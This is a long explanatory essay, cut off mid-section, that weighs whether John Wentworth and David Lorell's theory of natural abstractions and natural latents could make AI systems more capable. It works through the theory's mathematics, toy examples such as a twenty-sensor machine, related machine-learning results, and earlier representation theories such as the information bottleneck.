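# The risk that a successful theory of abstraction speeds up AI capabilities

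## What is a theory of abstraction, and what would count as success?

A theory of abstraction is a general account of which compact summaries of a system keep the information that matters elsewhere, and of how learners come to use them. A few researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, are trying to state such a theory mathematically. They hope it would let people locate familiar concepts inside an AI system and use them to steer it. The theory might also help developers build stronger systems, since finding good summaries of data is a large part of machine learning. How seriously to take that possibility depends largely on how much of the theory exists and what a finished version would let people do.

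Most of the work comes from John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, who has written much of the recent work with David Lorell. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, estimates that the field has between one and ten full-time researchers.

### Discarding detail

In this literature, abstraction means discarding detail while keeping whatever helps to predict distant parts of the world. A gear in a gearbox consists of an enormous number of vibrating atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth (2021) gives this example in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, along with the most common one, a gas in a closed box.

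Each collision between two gas molecules multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities, so even a tiny initial error soon leaves the observer knowing nothing useful about any particular molecule's position or speed. Collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box. After a short time, those three numbers (or the temperature in place of the energy) contain everything that an observer who isn't omniscient could use to predict the gas. Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update*, one of his yearly posts on strategy, stresses that this is true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because the chaos is a property of the gas and not of the observer.

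The same thing happens across space. Thermometers in opposite corners of the box give nearly the same reading, and someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the molecules in one corner by studying those in the other.

The natural abstraction hypothesis generalises from cases like this. The hypothesis is that most physical systems have much smaller summaries that contain the information relevant far from the system, that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily think with, and that many kinds of learner, including AI systems, converge on roughly the same ones.

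Wentworth treats this as mainly an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is suggestive but patchy. In episode 15 of the alignment podcast AXRP (2022), he pointed out that babies learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. Learning to sort images into apples and non-apples by brute force would take something like two to the power of a million examples, so babies must already have a short list of candidate concepts before they hear the word. This is a good argument that human concepts are not arbitrary, but a weaker one about minds in general, since human brains are all built much alike.

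*Natural Abstractions* (Jenner, Lang and Chan, 2023), an outside review of Wentworth's programme, found mixed evidence for the hypothesis in neural networks. Image-recognition networks often develop similar internal features, and the game-playing system AlphaZero learned some human chess concepts. But separate training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently on later tasks, and networks that learned small algebra problems developed different internal representations even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order. The hypothesis may hold for only some concepts.

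### Natural latents

The most developed part of the theory concerns latent variables. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that a model uses to explain observations. A latent L is a natural latent over observables X₁, …, Xₙ (for example, the molecular states of n well-separated regions of the gas) if it satisfies two conditions.

The first is mediation. The observables must be independent of one another once L is known:

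P(X₁, …, Xₙ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × … × P(Xₙ | L)

The second is redundancy. An observer must still be able to recover L after losing any one of the observables, so that for every i there is a function fᵢ with

L = fᵢ(all the observables except Xᵢ)

Temperature nearly meets both conditions. It accounts for what distant regions of the gas have in common, and it can still be measured if one region is lost.

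This form of redundancy comes from an earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Math*. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), the fullest statement of the theory, sets a stronger condition, that each observable alone must be enough to determine L. The two conditions are the same for two observables, because removing one leaves only the other, but they differ when there are many. Any 999 of a thousand rolls of a loaded die give nearly the same estimate of its bias as all thousand, but a single roll reveals very little. The usual remedy is to treat the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another.

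Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that any latent R that satisfies redundancy is a function of any latent M that satisfies mediation over the same observables. Anyone who knows M can therefore work out R.

With two observables, redundancy means that R equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent given M. Since both equal R, R is independent of itself given M. This can happen only if R has a single possible value for each value of M. The result extends to any number of observables and to the weaker form of redundancy, though the guarantees for approximate cases get looser as the number of observables grows.

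A natural latent satisfies both conditions, so by the theorem it is a function of every latent that mediates, and every redundant latent is a function of it. Two natural latents over the same observables must therefore carry the same information, whatever form each takes.

This makes the theorem interesting for translating between minds. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but have different internal variables, and the second agent has a latent that fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂. If the first agent's latent is natural, it is guaranteed to be a function of the second agent's latent, whatever the second agent's concepts look like. Wentworth gives an example in a 2023 forum dialogue, *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*. A medieval scholar believes in a mysterious essence of oak-ness that accounts for everything oaks have in common,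 while a modern biologist estimates the typical oak genome from a handful of trees. Although the scholar has never heard of DNA, the scholar's essence must implicitly include that genome.

Conversely, only a natural latent comes with this guarantee. The second agent might use X₁ or X₂ as its latent, since either one trivially mediates. To cover both cases, the first agent's latent must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

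Real systems meet these conditions only roughly, so approximate versions matter more than exact ones. Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a system falls short of each condition in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. With two observables, if mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂ bits, someone who knows M has at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about R.

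In their example, Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything, with every value equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. The two results nearly always agree, and knowing one leaves, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other. Mediation holds exactly because the flips are independent given the bias. So knowing the bias leaves, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

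Several limits restrict what the theorem could do by itself. Natural latents do not always exist. Two flips of a biased coin have none, not even an approximate one, because one flip is far too little to estimate the bias that links them. The theorem tolerates error in the two conditions but assumes that the agents agree exactly about the observables. It also applies only to an agent that has a mediating variable, which a giant table of memorised answers would not have.

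Wentworth and Lorell give an intuitive but unproven reason to expect such variables in practice. A system that must predict one thing from another through a narrow internal channel benefits from passing along the smallest sufficient summary, which is the natural latent where one exists. The natural abstraction hypothesis is still open, because the theorem shows only that certain concepts would translate between two minds if both had them. Experiment or further theory is needed to settle which minds do.

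### What alignment researchers want from it

In the 2023 dialogue, Wentworth envisions using a theory of abstraction to decode enough of an AI's internal language to state a goal in that language, and then pointing the AI's internal search process, which looks for ways to reach a goal, at the goal people have chosen. He calls this "retargeting the search". Concepts that translate reliably would also help people transfer the same goal to a more powerful successor.

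*The Plan − 2023 Version* explains that researchers who study the insides of neural networks have to guess which structures carry meaning. They have tried single neurons, directions in the space of a network's activity, and simple components of its weight matrices. Wentworth objects that in each case someone picked a structure that was easy to measure and then treated it as the natural unit. A theory of abstraction would give researchers a reason to choose one structure over another. He calls the lack of such a theory a bottleneck because he thinks many other approaches to alignment need one too.

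Some people who follow the work do not accept the last step. One commenter under the 2025 update argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on the particular architecture of the human mind, so an AI has no special reason to form them. Another doubted that a mind has a single place where a goal could be written, since values seem to be spread across habits, drives and principles. If they are right, a finished theory would be much less useful for alignment but could still be used for other purposes.

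### Three degrees of success

People who ask whether a successful theory of abstraction would be dangerous can mean very different things by success. Wentworth's posts describe three kinds of target, though he does not rank them, and they differ in what reaching them would let someone do.

The most modest theory of abstraction would describe which summaries of a system are natural, and why. Natural latents are a partial description, since a researcher can check whether a candidate summary, such as temperature, qualifies as one. A complete description would include what the 2023 plan calls a "grand theorem", linking the structures that form inside a trained system to the natural abstractions in its surroundings. Someone who had only this description would understand learning better but would still need other methods to build or inspect anything.

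The next step is a measuring tool for trained networks, which Wentworth calls a "pragmascope". One would train an ordinary network on some environment, look inside it for the structures that the grand theorem identifies, and translate them into a standard form that people can read. The network learns entirely by existing methods. The tool only reads off what the network has learned, though a developer could act on the readings.

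The most ambitious outcome is an efficient algorithm that finds natural summaries directly in raw data. Wentworth's 2021 project description calls something close to this, an abstraction thermometer, its "holy grail". He defined it as a system that provably learns every learnable abstraction in a fairly general class of environments and presents them legibly. Such a system is itself a learner, and of the three outcomes it bears most directly on capabilities.

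A description can come with a recipe for calculation, which makes it easy to mistake for an algorithm. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, another post in the series, gives a recipe that draws a fresh value for each observable at random from its distribution given the others. The full set of fresh values is itself a latent variable, which keeps whatever the observables share and loses the noise peculiar to each one. The post proves that if any latent over three or more observables is approximately natural in the strong sense, this one is too, with errors at most several times larger.

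The recipe is hard to apply to images. To draw one patch correctly from its distribution given all the other patches, one must already have an excellent model of images, which is what a learning algorithm is supposed to produce. The post tests the recipe on a normal distribution, where textbook formulas give the conditional distributions. It did about as well as the latent that generated the data (a redundancy error of 2.131 bits against 2.139), but neither error is small, and the test has little bearing on photographs or text.

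### Where the theory stands

By the end of 2025, the field had part of a description but neither of the other two. The 2025 update calls natural latents a "foothold", arguably the only rigorous one so far on the core problem, and lists what they leave unsolved.

The theory explains a lot about what information a summary must carry, but much less about what form it should take. A network could encode temperature in countless ways, and a measuring tool would have to recognise it in any of them. The theory also doesn't provide high-level laws. Natural latents may indicate that pressure, volume and temperature belong in a law about gases, but they don't supply the law. And no one knows how to go efficiently from a summary back to a realistic sample of the detail beneath it. Filling in a small region would first require drawing a realistic boundary around it, which is also an unsolved problem.

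These gaps all concern the physical side of the theory, where Wentworth and Lorell have done most of their work. They say the other side, how structure in the data ends up inside a trained network, is much less understood. They expect singular learning theory, a mathematical treatment of how networks settle on solutions, to be part of the answer. A commenter objected that the standard form of singular learning theory describes a learner that weighs every possible setting of the network at once, whereas real training moves step by step from one setting to the next, which restricts what a network can learn.

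Progress has been slower than Wentworth once expected. In the first version of *The Plan*, from 2021, he hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, but he reports none in his later plans. Jenner, Lang and Chan relate that the proof of a theorem that would have given natural summaries a standard and convenient mathematical form turned out to be wrong, and that Wentworth then put an 80% chance on the whole statement being false. The handling of approximation is an advance, though, because earlier results mostly concerned infinite limits, which no actual system reaches.

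Outside opinions of this work vary widely. One commenter on the 2025 update thought it amounted to understanding some toy cases a little better, and guessed that ten thousand people in history had contributed at least as much to the understanding of concepts. Another reader also doubted that natural latents were much progress, but ranked Wentworth's broader thinking about alignment above that of most academic philosophers. Wentworth and Lorell now spend most of their time looking for the next way to make progress, and they write that they do not yet know what it will be.

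## How could such a theory make AI systems more capable?

The argument is that a theory of abstraction would speed up capabilities by giving developers an exact description of a good summary of data. A learner with a good summary needs fewer examples and less computation to predict well. Developers today mostly train systems to predict and hope that good summaries form along the way, but with the theory they could train systems to form them directly. These systems would then reach a given level of skill with less data and computation, or a higher level with the same amount.

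There is probably room for such a gain. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, point out that the largest language models train on 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is more than 100,000 times what a child encounters before reaching adult-level competence. Children also see, touch and move things, so better summaries may explain only part of the difference.

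The claim that natural latents could lead to stronger AI systems is still an inference. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems are about which concepts translate between minds, and they don't include a training method. Nearly all the evidence for the claim comes from machine-learning research that doesn't use natural latents.

### Twenty sensors

Suppose twenty sensors monitor a machine that works half the time and is broken the other half. Each sensor gives a yes-or-no reading that matches the machine's state 90% of the time, and the sensors err independently. A learner sees only the readings.

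The most general model of the readings is a table with a probability for every combination. There are 2²⁰ combinations, and their probabilities must add up to one, so the table has 1,048,575 free parameters. A model with a hidden state has only 41. One parameter gives how often the machine is broken, and each of the 20 sensors has two more because it might be more reliable in one state than in the other.

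After 1,000 sets of readings, more than 99.9% of the table's entries would still have no data. The learner with the hidden state would already have estimated each sensor's reliability to within a percentage point or two. It never observes the state directly, but it can infer the state almost perfectly from a majority vote of the sensors.

The hidden state is also very nearly a natural latent. Mediation holds exactly, because the sensors err independently once the state is known. For redundancy, an observer who loses one sensor can still take the majority of the other 19, which is wrong only if at least ten of them err together:

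P(majority wrong) = Σ C(19, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 10 to 19, ≈ 0.0000039

That is about four times in a million. The stricter form of redundancy requires each observable alone to determine the latent, and it fails badly here because a single sensor leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the machine. Grouping the sensors solves this, as grouping did for the loaded die. If the first ten sensors count as one observable and the last ten as another, each group leaves only about 0.0027 bits of uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem then implies that any other variable that fully explains the connection between the two groups must determine the machine's state to within about 0.0054 bits.

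Soltanalian (2026) proves that this saving in data holds for one family of nonlinear functions. The paper, *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World*, studies what a learner should retain before it knows which questions it will face. For these functions, the error due to limited data is proportional to k/m, up to constant factors, where k is the number of unknown parameters and m is the number of samples (as long as m is larger than k). A learner with fewer parameters to learn therefore needs proportionally fewer samples to reach the same error.

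According to the same work, a compact summary is useful when many later questions depend on the same distinctions, as every question about the twenty sensors depends on the machine. But when the later tasks are independent of one another, a shared summary needs as much information as separate summaries combined. The argument for spillover therefore assumes that the tasks people want AI systems to do share a lot of structure, as the broad usefulness of language models suggests they do.

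### Training for natural latents

The most direct way to use the theory would be to put its conditions into the training objective, the score that a system learns to improve. With two groups of observables X₁ and X₂, a developer could add a penalty to the usual prediction error:

penalty = H(L | X₁) + H(L | X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | L)

The first two terms measure how uncertain an observer who has seen only one group remains about the latent L, which is the failure of redundancy. The third measures how much information the groups still carry about each other once L is known, which is the failure of mediation. In the sensor example, the machine's state has a penalty of about 0.005 bits. A summary that never changes is perfectly redundant but accounts for nothing the groups share, and its penalty is 0.99 bits. A copy of the first ten readings accounts for everything the groups share, but it also includes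 the individual sensors' errors, which can't be inferred from the other group, so its penalty is 4.7 bits.

This route needs only the most modest degree of success, a description of natural summaries, plus a way to calculate the penalty with little computation. The second requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because measuring how much information two halves of a photograph still share, given some summary, already takes a good model of photographs.

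None of the studies considered here trained a large system with this penalty, but two related results suggest that objectives aimed at hidden variables can make training much more efficient. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart study artificial sentences generated by a random grammar. The grammar starts from one hidden symbol and replaces it with a short string of other hidden symbols. It then replaces each of those in the same way, reaching the visible tokens after L levels. Each hidden symbol has m possible replacement strings, drawn from a vocabulary of v symbols.

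A learner that predicts tokens from tokens needs more samples for each higher level, because tokens related only through a distant common ancestor are weakly correlated. Each unresolved rule on the path between two tokens multiplies the number of samples needed by m, for a total of roughly v × m^(L+1). A learner that has worked out one level of hidden symbols can instead predict those symbols from one another, which makes the next level no harder than the first. It needs roughly v × m³ samples at any depth, ignoring logarithmic factors. With four replacements per symbol and ten levels, the first learner needs 4⁸, or about 65,000, times as many samples as the second.

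Korchinski and colleagues proved this for a clustering algorithm, under some assumptions about how evenly and distinctly the grammar uses its symbols. In their experiments, the number of samples grew as m to the power 3.1 for the clustering algorithm and 2.9 for a neural network trained end to end, close to the predicted 3. This is the best evidence that better summaries reduce the data needed, though real text doesn't come from a random grammar, so its ratio could be far smaller.

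The other result concerns real transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer can look back at any earlier token, so it does not have to compress the past. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) add a small network that must predict the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. They prove that if the model predicts both the next token and the next internal state perfectly, the internal state becomes a belief state, a summary of the past that contains everything useful for predicting the future.

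Teoh and colleagues report that their method outperforms ordinary next-token training on tests of reasoning, planning and language modelling. The extra network also speeds up text generation by up to 3.3 times, because it can draft several tokens ahead for the main model to check in one pass.

Neither experiment rewards natural latents in the full sense. A belief state mediates between past and future, but an observer usually can't recover it from the future alone. The whole past is itself a valid but very wasteful belief state. A hidden symbol in the random grammar likewise mediates between the tokens below it and the rest of the sentence, but only the tokens below it are guaranteed to reveal it. The theory could add the redundancy condition, which removes whatever a mediator keeps unnecessarily. That may be useful, but existing methods already come close to it. Several popular ones train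 a network to predict its own summary of one view of an image from another view, which pushes it to keep what the views share. Earlier theories such as the information bottleneck also included objectives that balance compression against prediction.

### Building the structure in

A developer could also design a network around the structure of natural latents, so that distant parts of the input can influence each other only through a small shared summary. In the sensor example, the network would pass all the readings through a single internal unit and make every prediction from that unit's value.

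To do this for images or text, the developer would have to know beforehand which parts of the input to treat as separate observables, how the summaries nest and what form each should take. That requires a much fuller description than the current one. The 2025 update to *The Plan* takes some first steps toward one. Natural-latent conditions can sometimes divide a summary into parts, for example by describing a physical circuit as separate wires and transistors. The update also asks why nearly every technical diagram consists of boxes joined by lines, and whether that format suits high-level descriptions in general. An answer might be usable as a plan for connecting the parts of a network.

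Researchers can already impose a known structure on a neural network. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes one method, interchange intervention training by Geiger and colleagues, which trains a network to behave like a causal model that the researcher supplies, even when its internal values are swapped between inputs. It is hard to know which causal model to supply, and a theory of abstraction might help.

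However, the best available evidence on architecture is discouraging. Korchinski and colleagues also analysed data2vec, an existing method that predicts its own internal features and has no special hierarchical design. The number of samples it needed also grew roughly as m³. They conclude that explicitly stacking several such predictors, as some researchers have proposed, is largely redundant. A good objective can sometimes produce the structure that a designer would otherwise have to build.

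A smaller gain could come from better training settings. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) analyses a measure of abstraction: how cleanly simple networks learn to represent the variables behind their data. The dataset determines the measure's final value, while the size of the initial weights determines its peak during training. Such results are useful to anyone who trains networks, even without a complete theory.

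### Planning over high-level variables

Good summaries can shorten a search for plans. A task with twenty steps and ten options at each step has 10²⁰ possible sequences. If the same task breaks into four stages with ten options each, there are 10,000 high-level plans. Each stage then has five detailed steps, which allow 100,000 sequences. If the planner can work on the stages separately, it has to check about 410,000 possibilities in total.

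Natural latents supply only the variables for such a plan. A planner also needs laws that predict how those variables change and a way to turn each high-level step into detailed actions. Both are among the gaps that Wentworth and Lorell list. This route therefore needs far more than the current description of natural latents, though it may not need an algorithm that finds abstractions in raw data.

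Machine-learning researchers have meanwhile made progress with systems that learn both the summaries and the laws from experience. Teoh and colleagues note that MuZero, which reached superhuman play in board games and video games, encodes what it has seen into an internal state and learns how each action changes that state. A theory of abstraction would have to improve on these learned summaries.

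Such a theory might help AI systems make long plans, because natural latents keep the information that remains relevant far away. But plans can also depend on details recorded in only one place. A computer password, for example, is hardly redundant, so a planner that kept only natural latents couldn't log in.

### Moving concepts between models

Alignment researchers want to translate concepts between models so that they can pass a goal to a more powerful successor. The same translation could also reduce the cost of training the successor. A developer would locate a concept in the old model and find or create the matching variable in the new one, so the new model wouldn't have to learn the concept again from examples.

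Transferring a concept between models requires the measuring tool, because the developer must find the concept in both models and write it in a common form. Developers have successfully combined separately trained networks by grafting and merging, which Wentworth and Lorell cite as a sign that networks converge on similar internal features. This success also means that some transfer is already possible without the theory.

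The theorem assumes that the old and new models agree about the observables, but developers train a new model so that it will predict some things better. The guarantee covers only the concepts on which the two models agree. Transferring those concepts would save the new model from having to learn them again, but it would not provide whatever makes the new model stronger than the old one.

### Finding what a model has failed to learn

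Test scores show which questions a model gets wrong, but they can hide problems with how it gets the others right. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Over many generations, volunteers on a website called Picbreeder chose the images they liked and so bred a small network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained another network by ordinary gradient descent to draw exactly the same picture.

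The two networks had the same output but were organised very differently inside. In the bred network, many internal units correspond to recognisable features of the face, and changing a single weight can smoothly open the mouth. In the trained network, the units form a disorganised patchwork, and changing a weight tends to distort the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured, because it handles one regularity in several disconnected places, and entangled, because it mixes together things that ought to vary separately.

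They could see the difference because each internal unit of these networks can be displayed as a picture, which isn't possible for a language model. The measuring tool Wentworth hopes for would do a similar job for much larger systems. A developer who found that a model had no clean variable for some concept could collect more data about that concept or change the training.

A tool that reads the concepts inside a network shows only what the network has, so a developer looking for missing concepts also needs something to compare it with. In the skull experiment, that was the bred network. For ordinary subjects, it could be a second model or a list of human concepts. To find abstractions that neither people nor existing models have noticed, the developer would need the algorithm that extracts abstractions directly from the environment.

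### Do networks find these summaries anyway?

The gain from the hidden state should be measured against an ordinary network, which would probably learn the machine. A comparison with the million-parameter table exaggerates the gain, because nobody would use such a table.

A network that must predict the twentieth sensor from the other nineteen faces one bit of uncertainty if it ignores them, but it can reduce this to about 0.47 bits by inferring the machine's state. The usual training objective therefore already gives a large reward for finding the hidden state. The solution is also easy to represent, because a network with one internal unit can add up the nineteen readings, convert the total into a probability that the machine is broken, and make the best possible prediction from that. A theory of abstraction would add practically nothing in this example.

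Transformers do something similar in more complicated cases. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) treats any sequence of tokens as the output of a hidden process and derives the internal geometry to expect if a network represents the parts of that process separately. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this approach to processes that influence one another. Transformers trained only to predict the next token formed separate representations of their beliefs about each part, and researchers could steer those beliefs individually by editing the representations. Keeping the parts separate saves a lot of space. For ten independent two-state processes, a network needs ten numbers to store its beliefs separately, but 1,023 to store a probability for every joint state.

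The experimenters can check this evidence because they know the hidden structure of the processes it comes from. It shows that ordinary prediction can find good summaries, but not that it always does. Teoh and colleagues observe that next-token training alone does not guarantee a belief state, and the skull networks clearly show that a network can produce correct outputs with poor internal organisation.

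Poor organisation also causes problems that matter to developers. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether poor organisation makes networks forget old skills while learning new ones. Their simplest task was the function y = |x|, whose graph is a symmetrical V. They built one network by hand to treat both sides of the V as a single regularity, and trained others to fit the function in the ordinary way. They then repeatedly retrained the networks on positive inputs only, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 in small steps and raising it again. After 20 cycles, the hand-built network still gave nearly correct answers for negative inputs, while the ordinary networks had forgotten far more.

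Lehman and Stanley got a similar result when they retrained the Picbreeder networks on part of the image, for example to open the skull's mouth. Adding spare neurons to the bred networks made them forget more, even though it didn't change the picture they first produced. This suggests that the networks' organisation affected how much they forgot.

In a further experiment, Lehman and Stanley trained new networks to draw the same images and also to match the pattern of distances inside a well-organised teacher network. These students forgot less than ordinary networks, though more than their teachers. So knowing what a good internal organisation looks like was enough to improve a new network, at least in a toy domain.

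But the students needed a teacher, and no general method exists for making one. A theory of abstraction might supply the missing standard, though this is an inference. Natural latents and Lehman and Stanley's notion of good organisation are different ideas, and nobody has shown that a network built around natural latents would be well organised in their sense. The benefit also disappeared when the new material didn't fit the existing organisation. All the networks forgot heavily when the experimenters asked for an arbitrary X on one side of the skull.

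So the gain from a theory would be whatever it adds to ordinary training, and increasingly to training that already includes objectives such as those of Korchinski and Teoh. There seems to be room for improvement, but much less than the sensor table implies.

Training may also be unable to reach a summary that the theory recommends. The commenter under the 2025 update to *The Plan* who stressed that real training moves step by step argued that if a solution has 1,000 parts that do nothing useful until all are in place, finding it takes time exponential in 1,000. If the network can learn it in pieces of at most 50 parts, each of which helps a little, the time is exponential in only 50. The argument was not rigorous, but it fits known cases. For example, gradient descent practically cannot learn some functions that depend on whether a hidden group of inputs contains an odd or even number of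 ones, even though these functions are very short to write down.

### Information that nobody can use

A more basic objection is that the mathematics of natural latents ignores how much computation is required. For example, a one-way permutation rearranges all strings of a given length in a way that is easy to carry out but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Because it only rearranges the strings, the scrambled version of a string contains exactly the same information as the original, but it is useless for almost any practical purpose.

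Soltanalian has proved a formal version of this, assuming that such permutations exist. In the proof, the data is a random string of n bits, and each later question is whether a chosen set of positions contains an odd or even number of ones. A learner who kept the original string can answer every question quickly. With limited computing time, a learner who kept only the scrambled string can do at most negligibly better than guessing, even though either string would be enough to answer every question given unlimited time.

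This problem doesn't show up in the sensor example because the hidden state there is a single bit, which can't be scrambled securely. Suppose there are 256 independent machines with twenty sensors each, so that the hidden state is a string of 256 bits. The string is nearly a natural latent, since majority votes recover all of it about 999 times in 1,000 even with a sensor missing. If the string is scrambled with a one-way permutation, the result still makes all the readings independent, because it determines the original. Anyone who can recover the original from the readings can also compute the scrambled version. The scrambled string therefore meets both conditions exactly as well as the original.

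The natural-latent conditions do not distinguish between the two strings. Neither does the translation theorem, which guarantees that one agent's concept is a function of another's, but not that anyone could calculate that function. This makes it less likely that concepts can be moved between models, and it would also affect a training objective that measured only information.

Computational limits matter for transformers too. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a simple rule for updating a row of cells, applied eight times. Researchers believe this process is hard to reverse. The models learned to predict the final row from the first as well as is theoretically possible, but never reached that limit when predicting the first row from the last, even though the total amount to learn is the same in both directions under classical information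 theory.

A good reply on the theory's behalf is that real networks have to use their own summaries, so training has no reason to produce one that is impossible to decode. If a network could generate realistic sensor readings from the scrambled string, anyone could take majority votes of those readings to recover the original string, which would reverse the permutation. So if the permutation is one-way, no efficient system can generate readings from the scrambled string. The two natural-latent conditions allow the scrambled version, but requiring a summary to support efficient generation would rule it out.

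The reply preserves the idea of a useful natural summary, but only by adding something the present theory lacks. It also does not address milder problems. For example, the representation of a skull that a network learned by gradient descent worked perfectly well for drawing the original picture but much less well for changing it.

### Why representation and sampling matter most

Of the unsolved problems listed in the 2025 update to *The Plan*, the most relevant to capabilities are which representations are natural and how to sample low-level detail efficiently. Both concern what a system can do with a summary.

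With a theory of representation, a developer would know what form the variables in a network should take. The developer could then train networks towards that form, use it as a standard for diagnosing them, or use it as a common format for moving concepts between models. At present, a developer training for natural latents would know roughly what information to reward but not how to arrange it so that later layers can use it.

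Efficient sampling may matter even more. A method that could fill in realistic detail from a high-level description would be a generative model, like those that companies now train at great expense to produce text, images and video. A planner could use it to turn high-level steps into detailed actions. The method would also remove the main obstacle to the resampling recipe described earlier. The recipe would then start to resemble an algorithm for finding natural summaries in data, which is the most ambitious of the three degrees of success.

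Theories that take computing limits into account already lead to practical advice. Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity, which is roughly the amount of structure that a learner with a fixed computing budget can extract from a dataset. In one experiment, they trained models on chess games written with the moves either before or after the final board position. Predicting the moves from the final position was harder and gave worse scores, but the models learned more structure from it. Finzi and colleagues propose using epiplexity to choose training data, and they find that it tends to correlate with how well models perform on unfamiliar tasks. A theory of abstraction that also took computing limits into account could become similarly useful to developers.

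The alignment uses also depend on a theory of representation, since the measuring tool needs one. But alignment may not need fast sampling, because people could locate a concept and point an AI at it without being able to generate realistic examples. Solving fast sampling might therefore help capabilities more than safety.

### Which routes remain plausible

The theory would most plausibly make AI systems more capable by supplying a training objective. This route requires the least from the theory, and related objectives have already reduced the data needed to learn artificial grammars and improved real transformers. How much natural latents would add to those objectives is unknown. It could be little, because the most obvious version of redundancy resembles what existing methods reward when they compare two views of the same thing.

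Diagnosis is also plausible, and it is harder to separate from the alignment work because it would use the tool that Wentworth wants to build. Its value to developers depends on whether they can repair the faults they find. Lehman and Stanley's students are an encouraging sign, but they only learned to draw skulls, butterflies and apples. Moving concepts between models could save some training costs where the models agree, if translating the concepts takes little computation.

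Better planning first requires high-level laws and efficient sampling, and MuZero and its successors already learn workable substitutes for those laws. Specially designed architectures look least promising, since a general-purpose network trained on a suitable objective seems to develop much of the same structure. All these judgements ignore the obstacles to using a new method at the scale of the leading systems.

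An efficient algorithm for extracting abstractions would change this ranking, because it would learn the summaries itself and could supply whatever the other routes need. It is also the outcome furthest from anything Wentworth and Lorell have produced. The current description of natural latents gives developers two conditions to aim for, but it doesn't offer an efficient way to measure them in realistic data or guarantee that a summary that meets them will be usable.

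## Have theories of representation improved machine learning before?

Theories of what makes a good representation have produced working methods several times, but the gains have usually been small. Well-known examples include the information bottleneck, disentanglement, coding-rate reduction and LeJEPA. The best networks built from them roughly matched the standard methods of their day, and none of the papers about them reports that a leading language model uses the resulting methods.

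Researchers sometimes derive a new training objective or architecture from a theory, and the theory then deserves some of the credit for whatever the method achieves. Other theories explain why an existing method works. Only the first kind is direct evidence of spillover, although a good explanation may help people improve a method later. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) complains that most theory in its own area justified methods that other researchers had already found by experiment, and gave developers little guidance.

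### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck in 1999. Their idea was that a good summary Z of an input X keeps what helps to predict a target Y and forgets everything else about X. This gives a single quantity to maximise:

I(Z; Y) − β × I(Z; X)

I(Z; Y) is the number of bits the summary contains about the target, I(Z; X) is the number it contains about the input, and β is the penalty for each bit kept. In the example of the twenty sensors, let the first ten readings be the input and the last ten the target. A full copy of the first ten readings keeps about 5.7 bits, but only about 1 bit of that helps predict the last ten. An estimate of whether the machine is broken keeps just that 1 bit. With β at 0.1, the copy scores about 0.4 and the estimate about 0.9.

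Both quantities are very hard to calculate for images. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, got round this by optimising a bound on the formula. Their network turns each image into a bell-shaped cloud of possible summaries and picks a point from the cloud at random. A second network predicts the label from that point. The loss is

−log q(y | z) + β × KL[p(z | x) ‖ N(0, I)]

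The first term is the prediction error. The second measures how far the image's cloud lies from a standard cloud that is the same for every image, so it penalizes each detail that distinguishes one image from the others.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the method cut the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13%, or 25 fewer mistakes in 10,000 test images. A rival technique, the confidence penalty, had reached 1.17% in its inventors' experiments. Alemi and colleagues got only 1.36% when they ran it with slightly different settings, so the change of settings made nearly as much difference as the new theory.

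Alemi and colleagues also added the bottleneck to the features of an existing network for ImageNet, a set of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The resulting network reached 80.12% accuracy while keeping only about 45 bits of information about each photograph. The same added layers without the bottleneck reached 78.75%, but the original network reached 80.4%. They attribute the shortfall to limited training and tuning, and say their MNIST results are not state of the art either. The benefit was clearer for robustness. An attack designed to make networks label photographs as soccer balls always worked on the ordinary networks, but it worked on only 17 of 30 photographs when the network had the bottleneck.

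The theory led to this method, but it did not lead to the much more widely used variational autoencoder, which learns to compress data and regenerate it. The variational autoencoder is a special case of an unsupervised bottleneck with β set to 1, but its inventors published it before Alemi and colleagues explained the connection.

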